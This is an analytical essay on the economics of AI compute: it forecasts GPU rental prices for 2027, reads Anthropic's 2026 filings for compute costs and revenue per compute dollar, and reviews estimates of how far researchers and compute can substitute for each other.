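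The $50 million probably refers only to compute that serves customers. Dwarkesh expected Anthropic to end 2026 with annual revenue of $100–150 billion, and Patel expected it to have slightly more than 5 gigawatts of compute. That is $20–30 million of revenue per megawatt of total compute. Patel's rough figure for leading developers is that 40% of compute serves customers, which would raise revenue to $50–75 million per megawatt serving customers.

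A bid for more compute should depend on what one more megawatt would earn, which can be much less than the average. Suppose each serving megawatt earns $50 million and brings $10 million in other costs, such as commissions to cloud companies that resell the model. A developer that is turning customers away could pay up to $40 million for another megawatt. But a developer that has to cut its token prices to fill the new capacity earns less from it. If ε is the price elasticity of demand for its tokens,

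revenue from one more megawatt = average revenue × (1 + 1/ε).

If ε is −2, the extra revenue is $25 million, and the developer can pay only $15 million. It might bid more for research compute, hoping to earn the money back with a later model.

Market prices are well below Anthropic's limit because Anthropic and OpenAI take only about 30% of the compute coming online in 2026, and owners have to rent the rest to customers who earn less from it. Patel points out that anyone can rent a rack of Blackwell chips, run an openly available model such as Kimi on it, and take in more than the $10–15 million per megawatt that the chips cost. To get 70% of the new compute in 2028, the two companies would have to outbid all these users, which Patel thinks would take $25–50 million per megawatt.

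### The argument for a tenfold price

Dwarkesh's essay begins with a gap between two growth rates. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in a year, while compute at the leading developers had tripled. The essay asks what would have to happen for Anthropic to repeat this and reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Revenue is, by definition, a product of four things:

revenue = amount of compute × price of compute × share used for serving × revenue per dollar of serving compute.

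If revenue grows tenfold and the amount of compute threefold, the other three together must grow 3.3 times.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for serving, determines revenue per dollar of serving compute. Dwarkesh estimates that Anthropic's margin rose from 40% in 2025 to probably more than 80% on its Fable model in 2026. At 40%, a dollar of serving compute brings in $1.67, and at 80% it brings in $5. This threefold increase could account for nearly all of the past year's gap without any rise in compute prices.

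Doing it again would be much harder. If only margins changed, they would have to reach 94%, and Dwarkesh doubts that competition would allow this. A developer that already uses half its compute for serving can at most double that share, and only by stopping research. If neither the margin nor the serving share changed, the price of compute would have to rise 3.3-fold. Alternatively, the price could double while the margin rose from 80% to 88%.

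So even with tenfold revenue growth, this reasoning supports roughly a tripling of the price in a year. The larger numbers come from a separate argument about the value of the work an AI could do. Dwarkesh argues that if one H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the spot price.

A year has 8,760 hours, so $250,000 a year is about $28.50 an hour. The multiple depends on the H100 price used as the divisor. The table also gives results for a $100,000 salary, which Patel used in a similar calculation.

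| H100 price in 2026 | Per hour | Multiple at $250,000 a year | Multiple at $100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, January | about $2.00 | 14 | 5.7 |
| Transaction index, October | $2.74 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Median advertised rate, October | $3.53 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Nebius on-demand rate, from October | $4.50 | 6 | 2.5 |

EconoTimes reported the October index and median, and the Nebius rate comes from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). A fifteenfold increase requires an H100 price of $1.90 an hour, slightly below the January price. At the October transaction price, the increase would be about tenfold.

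The assumption about salary matters even more than the choice of price. Working hours matter too, because a chip can run all year while a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours. An AI that worked at human speed would therefore do the job of more than four people, but nobody knows whether a single H100 could run such an AI.

### Why the price may rise much less

One good objection from Dwarkesh Patel's readers was that a chip's rent needn't equal the value of the work it does. If many companies offered equally good AI engineers, competition would drive down what they could charge. But that wouldn't necessarily lower the price of chips, because those companies would also be bidding against one another for compute. Rents would stay low only if chips became plentiful or the work became less valuable.

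The work would probably become less valuable. Dwarkesh roughly estimates that a gigawatt could run about a million AI workers, so the 50 gigawatts Patel expects the world to add in 2027 could run 50 million. Dwarkesh answers that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, since a larger workforce specializes and invents more. But immigrants also spend their wages, and they arrive slowly enough for other workers to change occupations, whereas a company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has a free chip. One reader suggested that the $250,000 might fall to $50,000 once AI took over coding. At that value, an H100 would be worth $5.70 an hour, about twice the October price.

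Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge, and so what they can bid for compute. Dwarkesh expects expensive compute to weaken this competition. Suppose a task takes $1 of chip time on either kind of model. The leading developer charges $4 on top of that, and the company hosting the open model charges 20 cents, so the leading model costs about four times as much. If chip time triples in price, the totals are $7 and $3.20, and the leading model costs only about twice as much. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect. The effect is much weaker if the open model needs less compute. If the open model needs a fifth as much, the saving from using it grows from $4.60 to $6.20 per task when chip prices triple.

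High prices also encourage new supply. In their interview, Dwarkesh put the cost of enough factory capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year at about $6 billion, and the revenue from one gigawatt at $100 billion a year. That gap should attract a great deal of investment. Patel agreed, but said that demand takes years to reach the companies that make mirrors and other parts for ASML's machines. Demand is already having some effect. TSMC is spending $60–64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026 and plans to spend more over 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

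Dwarkesh acknowledges that past predictions of scarcity are a reason for caution. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. After inflation they became cheaper, and Ehrlich lost, though he would have won in some other decades. Dwarkesh thinks compute is different because its supply responds more slowly than mining does and it has fewer substitutes. That is plausible over two or three years, but much less convincing over ten, the length of the bet.

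Financing is another reason to expect a smaller rise. Patel predicts that most deals will stay below $20 billion per gigawatt a year, even at the end of 2027. A typical cloud company can't borrow the money for a data center until a customer has promised to rent it. The customer therefore negotiates before the chips exist, when the cloud company needs the contract as much as the customer needs the compute. Only a company rich enough to build before it has a customer can sell scarce, finished capacity to the highest bidder.

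SpaceX did this, which is why its prices are so different. Its finance chief said compute was selling for slightly above a range of $30–50 per watt, 고 reported for the Korean outlet Newspim in October 2026. That is just over $50 million per megawatt, close to the $48 million implied by Google's contract. Prices for finished capacity could therefore double while most developers' average costs rose by far less, so forecasters have to specify which of the two they are predicting.

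### How prices could fall

Rents fell for two years before the 2026 shortage, and they could fall again if developers' revenue is lower than expected while construction continues. In one scenario Patel describes, regulators or safety concerns keep the best models off the market, so competitors catch up with the models that are on sale, and revenue per megawatt levels off or falls. Developers would then have to lower their bids for compute.

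Patel's firm projects about $11 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029, $5 trillion of it borrowed. Owners have to repay this debt whether or not they find renters, so in a glut they would accept almost any rent that covered their running costs. For the NVL72 rack in the earlier example, those costs are about 52 cents per GPU-hour, compared with a full cost of $3.47.

Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. He also estimates what it would rent for if Nvidia could supply unlimited numbers of newer chips. An H100 would then have to match their cost for the same work, so it would rent for about $1.00 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. By this estimate, scarcity accounted for more than 60% of the $2.74 that renters paid in October, and the price could fall by that much if supply caught up, even without a collapse in demand.

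Lenders were already worried in autumn 2026. CoreWeave's borrowing costs jumped and shares in neoclouds fell, even though rents were rising. Tighter credit can lower prices right away by forcing indebted owners to rent out chips cheaply, but it also supports prices a year or two later by canceling data centers that would have opened then.

A glut is more likely in 2028 than in 2027. Most of TSMC's extra N3 plants, the new memory factories and ASML's larger output should arrive between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. Chipmakers expect demand to exceed supply through at least 2028, and the sales chief of Nebius, a neocloud, expects to sell all of its 2027 capacity. These forecasts are informed, but they come from sellers, and sellers of chips and memory have misjudged booms before.

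### A worked forecast for 2027

Patel expects the world to have somewhat more than 200 gigawatts of AI compute at the end of 2028. Subtracting the yearly additions gives about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 130 at the end of 2027, an increase of about 1.6 times. To estimate the effect on price, an analyst can use

new price ÷ old price = (demand growth ÷ supply growth)^(1/|ε|).

Here demand growth is the factor by which buyers would increase their use of compute if the price stayed the same, and ε is their price elasticity of demand. Both are guesses, so it is best to try several values.

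| Demand growth at unchanged prices | Price change if ε = −1 | Price change if ε = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | −20% | −36% |
| 1.6 times | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 times | +23% | +51% |
| 3 times | +85% | +240% |

For the price to rise tenfold in 2027, demand would have to grow about 16-fold if the elasticity is −1, or about 5-fold if it is −0.5. That would probably require AI that can soon replace skilled employees outright. A more reasonable main forecast is that the price per megawatt at the end of 2027 will be between one and two times its late-2026 level. A fall of a third is also a serious possibility, and any developer should plan for it.

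These are prices per megawatt. Patel says that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so the price of a given amount of computation could fall even if the price of a megawatt doubled.

### Indicators to watch

The best evidence will come from revenue and contracts. An analyst can divide the increase in a developer's yearly revenue by the megawatts it added for serving. Developers can bid more for compute if this figure keeps rising as capacity grows, but not if it falls toward the cost of compute.

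| Indicator | Sign of much higher prices | Sign of falling prices |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per added serving megawatt | Rises above $50 million | Falls toward $10–15 million |
| Large contracts signed before construction | Many above $20 million per megawatt | New contracts below $10 million |
| Renewals for older chips | Above the original rate | Well below the original rate |
| HBM contracts for 2028 | Higher prices, full order books | Lower prices, unsold output |
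| Pay for programmers as AI takes over their work | Holds steady | Drops sharply |

Contracts signed before construction are the most direct test of Patel's forecast, because customers have the stronger bargaining position in them. Prices rising above $20 million per megawatt in these contracts would be good evidence that scarcity had spread beyond finished capacity.

Epoch AI estimates what share of the world's advanced wafers, packaging and HBM goes into AI chips each quarter. Once that share stops rising, further growth in the supply of compute has to come from new factories and better chips. ASML plans to update its long-term outlook on June 10, 2027, which should show whether it can make more than 110 EUV machines in 2028.

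Weekly rental prices are much less useful. In the week to November 28, 2026, the price of a B200 rose 4.7% while that of the closely related B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If prices for several chips, including contract prices, moved in the same direction for several months, that would be a reason to change the forecast.

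## Reading a developer's accounts for what compute costs it

To forecast how compute prices will affect a developer, an analyst needs to know how much the developer spends on compute and how much it earns from it. Until 2026 outsiders worked this out from chip counts and leaked documents. Then some developers began selling shares to the public and had to publish accounts. Analysts still need the older methods, because many developers publish no accounts of their own and few disclose what a particular model cost to train.

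### What a training run costs

The best-known estimates come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covers 41 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive at release. It found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

Their preferred method treats a training run as using up part of the value of the chips. They start with what a chip cost to buy, including its share of the server, and add 23% for the network that connects the servers. They then reduce this by 28% for each year the hardware has aged, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The cost of the run is

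value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32,

plus electricity. The factor 0.32 is the same yearly decline, expressed as a continuous rate. If a developer uses 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each for 90 days, the run costs about $24 million, although the chips cost $300 million.

The gap was even wider for OpenAI's GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimated that its final training run cost $40 million and the hardware $800 million. A newcomer would have needed the larger sum to train such a model on its own chips. The $40 million is closer to the depreciation that OpenAI's suppliers bore, since the chips were later used for other work.

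A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the rental price. It gives almost the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year, but its cost estimates are about twice as high on average, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. The depreciation method assumes that chips lose value every year, which fits 2026 poorly. So for a developer that could sublet its chips, the rental price is now the better measure.

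For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development process. They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments and failed attempts, and they estimated staff pay from the lists of contributors. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

Training costs kept growing at about the same rate for at least two more years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million. Assuming GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million at rental prices, twice its depreciation cost, growth of 2.4 times a year would bring the cost to about $430 million by early 2025.

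### Most research compute goes to other things

Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on R&D compute. Epoch AI's evidence for OpenAI comes from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training in 2024, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'". Amortizing an expense spreads it over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion was only one year's share. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion.

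Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million, or a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They took R&D compute spending from the companies' prospectuses. They then estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it to dollars, assuming that chips ran at 15–35% of their peak speed in most training. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

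The MiniMax figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the figure to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

These shares are much smaller than Cottier and colleagues assumed. Their multiplier of 1.2 to 4 means that the final run takes at least a quarter of the compute. Definitions partly explain the difference, because a company's yearly R&D bill includes work on models it will release later or not at all. But adding up the training costs of a developer's published models misses most of its research compute, and so most of its exposure to the price of compute.

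### Where compute appears in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, is the most detailed source on any frontier developer. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later.

Anthropic reports a total for compute and infrastructure. This total includes data-center space, leased equipment and energy as well as cloud fees, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The income statement splits the same spending across three lines. Cost of revenue covers running Claude for paying customers. R&D covers experiments, training and Claude's use inside the company. Sales and marketing includes free access to Claude, along with commissions to the cloud companies that resell it.

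Tom's Hardware used these lines to estimate the split.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
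| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |

The serving figure is a maximum, presumably because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. An analyst who treated cost of revenue as the developer's total compute spending would miss almost three-quarters of that spending.

The accounts don't separate final training runs from other research. If final runs took 10–23% of R&D compute, as at the three companies studied by Epoch AI and by Denain and Wu, Anthropic spent between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion on all of its final runs in those six months. Cottier and colleagues projected in 2024 that a single run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. That now looks plausible, though Anthropic's accounts aren't detailed enough to confirm it.

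In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion, or 58% of its revenue. The Tribune (2026) reports that $5 billion of capacity came from short-term commitments, which Anthropic called significantly more expensive than multi-year agreements. If this capacity cost 50% more than it would have under multi-year agreements, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra. If it cost twice as much, the extra was $2.5 billion.

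Subtracting the $5 billion leaves $4.9 billion for long-term capacity, which is less than the second quarter's entire compute bill. Long-term capacity presumably didn't shrink, so Anthropic must already have been buying some short-term capacity in the spring. The SpaceX contract may account for much of that short-term capacity, since its original monthly fee comes to $3.75 billion a quarter and its notice period is short.

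Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, which it blamed mainly on short-term compute. That explanation is only partly convincing, because operating income fell by $1.5 billion while stock-based pay and donation-matching charges rose by about $1.8 billion. Without those charges, operating income rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. The effect of expensive compute is easier to see in the adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and fell from 19% to 15%. If the margin had stayed at 19%, Anthropic would have earned about $0.7 billion more in the third quarter.

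### Revenue per compute dollar

A company's revenue per compute dollar is its revenue divided by its compute expense. Anthropic's was $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives revenue for each quarter of 2026, and the remaining figures follow from yearly and half-yearly totals and reported growth rates.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar |
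|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.95 billion | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

Efficiency improved, but timing probably contributed at least as much to the jump in revenue per compute dollar in early 2026. Anthropic links the jump to having bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it set much of its 2026 compute budget when it expected far less revenue. In 2025 it was planning on revenue of $15.2 billion for the whole of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), but it earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months. When a developer buys compute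 ahead, its revenue per compute dollar rises if demand exceeds the plan and falls if demand is disappointing.

Quarter-to-quarter changes show the third-quarter shift more clearly than the averages do. Anthropic's revenue rose by $3.15 for each additional dollar of compute expense between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only $1.25 between the second and third. The short-term capacity was expensive, and Anthropic had also cut its prices, which it estimated had reduced revenue by about $600 million. Some of the new compute also went to research, which brings in no revenue in the quarter when the company pays for it.

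Comparisons between developers need another adjustment. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that when a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the part the cloud company keeps. These marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that partner fees rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting that increase lowers Anthropic's revenue per compute dollar for the half-year from $1.82 to about $1.52. A developer that records only its own share of such sales would look less productive just because of its accounting.

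### How accurate were the leaks?

Analysts can check earlier estimates against Anthropic's accounts, which is useful because they still depend on leaks for other developers. The fullest estimate is Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending. It used reports in The Information that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training and earned a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implied $2.7 billion of spending on inference.

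| Item | Earlier report or estimate | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion |
| All operating expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion |
| Revenue, first nine months of 2025 | $2.55 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion |
| Compute, first and second quarters of 2026 | about $3 billion, then $6 billion | $3.4 billion, then $5.6 billion |

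Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives the expenses for 2025, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* had collected the early report on first-quarter revenue. The leaks were very accurate on revenue and only about 7% too low on compute for 2025, but much worse on total expenses. Half of that error came from a $1.5 billion legal settlement, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Epoch AI had also worked backward from a loss before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, which leaves out some expenses.

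Compute spending therefore rose by about 64% between the first and second quarters of 2026, less than the doubling in the press reports. Rounding two estimates in opposite directions exaggerated the growth.

Leaks about a single supplier need more care because they may cover only part of a developer's compute spending. OSNews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* (2025) reports that Anthropic's bills from Amazon's cloud, obtained by the writer Ed Zitron, came to $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic's accounts show $4.38 billion of compute and infrastructure for the same months, so Amazon's bill was about three-fifths of the total. Zitron was right that Anthropic was spending more on Amazon's services than it earned in revenue. OSNews also repeated the prediction that the gap would widen as the company grew, but within a year revenue was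 well above the whole compute bill.

Forecasts of margins were less reliable than reports of past spending. The Decoder reported leaked projections that Anthropic's gross margin would reach 50% in 2025, or 47% including free users. The margin was 12% in the first half of that year, so Anthropic would have needed about 49% in the second half to reach even 40% for the full year.

### OpenAI and smaller developers

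OpenAI has postponed its share sale, but Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarizes them as $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. That roughly matches the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year, although the payments to Microsoft may cover more than compute, and OpenAI had other suppliers. If OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute, it earned about $0.82 of revenue per dollar of compute, compared with $0.63 for Anthropic in the same year.

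Epoch AI's figures allow a wider comparison.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | $0.54 |
| Anthropic, 2025 (from leaks) | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | $0.66 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | $0.29 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | $0.14 |

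All four spent most of their compute on R&D, but the two Chinese companies had much less revenue to pay for it. Staff accounted for only 15% of MiniMax's expenses and 23% of Z.ai's. Google and Meta are harder to compare, since they own most of their chips and use them for search, advertising, other products and model development. An analyst would have to estimate how many chips the AI researchers use and apply an hourly cost of ownership.

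### Profit figures that mislead

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about nine times its compute bill. Almost none of the loss had to do with compute. Amazon, Google and other investors had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and the increase counts as a loss because the notes are a debt (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*).

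Suppose a company has issued an investor a note that will convert into shares now worth $1 billion. If the company's value triples, the note is worth $3 billion and the company records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. Changes in the value of such notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's half-year loss and $21.9 billion of its $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter.

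The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, recommends treating the notes as if they had already become shares. The cost then falls on the other shareholders, whose stakes shrink, and doesn't affect what Anthropic can spend on chips. Anthropic's cash supports this view, because in June 2026 it still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $141.1 billion since its founding. To see the effect of compute prices, an analyst should start from operating income, before these charges.

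Gross margin misleads in the opposite direction because it excludes the cost of developing models, which is counted as R&D. Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, which resembles a mature software business. Conventional software companies use the same accounting, but their products sell for years. At Anthropic, models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue (OnlyCFO, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). Development is a recurring expense for a company that must replace its product twice a year.

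OnlyCFO calculates that gross margin would drop to about 55.5% if half of R&D were counted as a cost of revenue. The choice of half is arbitrary, but the calculation implies that R&D cost about $9.7 billion in total, of which compute was at least 61%. That is near the top of the 47–64% range that Cottier and colleagues found for hardware, although the methods differ greatly.

The opposite mistake is to subtract all compute costs from revenue and call the remainder gross margin. For the first half of 2026 that gives 45%, which would suggest that Anthropic has little to gain from serving another customer. The 85% figure better shows whether existing customers cover the cost of the chips they use, while the 45% figure is closer to what the business has left after keeping its models up to date.

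Revenue can be stated as a run rate or as the total for a period. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) defines Anthropic's "run-rate revenue" as usage fees from the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026, while third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. Dividing the October figure by annualized third-quarter compute expense would give $2.03 of revenue per compute dollar instead of $1.72, and the decline since spring would almost disappear, so both numbers in the ratio should cover the same months.

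Leases may cause a similar problem from 2027, when more of the Google-designed chips that Anthropic is leasing through Broadcom come online. American accounting rules treat some leases much like purchases on credit, with part of each payment recorded as interest. Interest is deducted after operating income is calculated, so operating income may never reflect some of the cost of those chips. The current bill also excludes the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to future spending, mostly on compute.

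### What a 20% price rise would do

Contracts delay the effect of a price rise, so the increase in Anthropic's third-quarter bill depends on how much of the $9.86 billion is repriced. Assuming the company buys the same amount of compute, a 20% rise adds $1 billion if only the $5 billion of short-term capacity is repriced, and almost $2 billion if the full $9.86 billion is.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Actual | Short-term capacity reprices | Everything reprices |
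|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill | $9.9 billion | $10.9 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Share of revenue | 58% | 64% | 70% |
| Revenue per compute dollar | $1.72 | $1.56 | $1.43 |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.5 billion |

The $1 billion figure is a better estimate for the first few quarters after a price rise, and even that may be too high, because short contracts also have fixed prices until they end. The $2 billion figure applies only after the long contracts expire. Some of the bill, such as energy, may not change with chip rents.

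New capacity also adds to Anthropic's exposure to price rises. Its compute bill grew by $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters. If it bought another $4 billion of capacity per quarter and paid 20% more for it, the price rise would cost a further $0.8 billion. Anthropic expects to keep using more short-term compute in the near term, so its bill is becoming more sensitive to the current price.

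Gross margin would barely reflect any of this. At the first half's level of spending, a 20% rise in the cost of all compute would lower gross margin only from 85% to about 82%, but it would reduce operating income for the half-year by $1.8 billion.

Revenue per compute dollar gives a quick way to compare developers. If a price rise applies to all of a developer's compute, dividing the percentage rise by revenue per compute dollar gives the extra cost as a share of revenue. A 20% rise would take about 12% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. On 2025 figures, it would take 24% of OpenAI's, 68% of MiniMax's and 142% of Z.ai's. The Chinese developers would have to raise money or use less compute, because they could not realistically raise customer prices enough to cover the difference.

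If a developer responds to a price rise by using less compute, its bill grows less, but the increase then understates its loss. With an elasticity of demand of −0.5, Anthropic would respond to a 20% price rise by using about 9% less compute, and its bill would grow by $0.9 billion instead of $2 billion. Its accounts wouldn't show the rest of the loss, which would come from experiments it didn't run and customers it didn't serve.

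## Whether researchers can replace compute, or compute researchers

When compute prices rise, hiring more researchers helps only if careful planning can replace experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, however well designed, the extra staff will spend their time waiting for chips. Whether planning can replace experiments also affects how quickly AI could speed up its own development, because a company can add AI systems that do research much faster than it can build data centers.

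### The cheapest mix of people and compute

Economists describe such choices with a production function, a formula for how much a firm gets out of its inputs. Here the output is research effort, F. The inputs are research compute, K, meaning compute for experiments but not for final training runs, and cognitive labor, L, the thinking and programming that researchers do. A common choice of formula is

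F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds research back. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). At σ = 0, compute and labor work only in fixed proportions.

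At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on labor. Otherwise the developer could move a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money. With r for the price of a unit of compute and w for the wage, this means

effort from one more unit of compute ÷ effort from one more unit of labor = r/w.

In the formula for F, the left side equals γ/(1−γ) × (L/K)^(1/σ). It falls as the developer adds compute per researcher, because each further experiment helps less. Solving for K/L gives

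K/L = [γ/(1−γ)]^σ × (w/r)^σ.

The ratio of compute to labor is therefore proportional to the ratio of wages to compute prices, raised to the power σ. If wages double relative to compute prices, a developer with a σ of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, and one with a σ of 0.5 will use about 1.4 times as much.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Taking logarithms turns this rule into a straight line with slope σ, so economists can estimate σ from what companies bought. Whitfill and Wu (2025) did this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They used 27 data points from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company for one year.

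- Labor is each company's headcount from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff.
- Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind in 2014–2023 and OpenAI in 2016–2018. For the other firm-years, about half of the total, Whitfill and Wu relied on job postings, salary websites and news reports.
- Compute prices are cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, converted to a price per FLOP.
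- Training compute is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the notable models each company trained that year.
- Research compute is one-third of training compute, for every company in every year.

With raw compute as the input, they estimated a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and researchers are needed in fixed proportions.

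The answers differ because frontier models grew so much. Suppose that over several years the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, wages double and a company's headcount grows fivefold, while its training compute and research compute both grow a thousandfold. Wages have risen 20-fold relative to the price of a FLOP, and compute per employee has risen 200-fold. Since 200 is about 20^1.8, σ is about 1.8. But an experiment at frontier scale now needs a thousand times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages. The number of these experiments per employee has fallen only to a fifth. Since 5 is about 50^0.4, σ is about 0.4.

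Which version is better depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are reliable, a company can run many of them, and raw compute is a sensible measure. If many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, the number of tests near full scale is the better measure.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The one-third rule is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu took it from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. That would mean other R&D used nine times as much as final runs, which is 27 times the ratio the rule assumes.

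An error of that kind doesn't affect the raw-compute estimate if it is the same every year, because it shifts the line without changing its slope. The estimate would be wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed over time. If wages rose tenfold relative to compute prices over the period and the ratio tripled, the correct σ would be about 3.1. Under the same assumption about wages, σ would be about 2.1 if the ratio fell to a third, and 1 if it fell to about a fortieth. The conclusion that compute and labor are substitutes therefore holds despite moderate errors in the ratio.

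The frontier-experiment estimate is much less reliable. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company ran the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year, so there is no variation from which to measure how companies adjusted that number. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the estimate of σ reflects only how headcount varied with prices among training runs of a given size. A σ of −0.10 means that it hardly varied. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot. The estimate is a reasonable hypothesis about research, but there is very little evidence for it.

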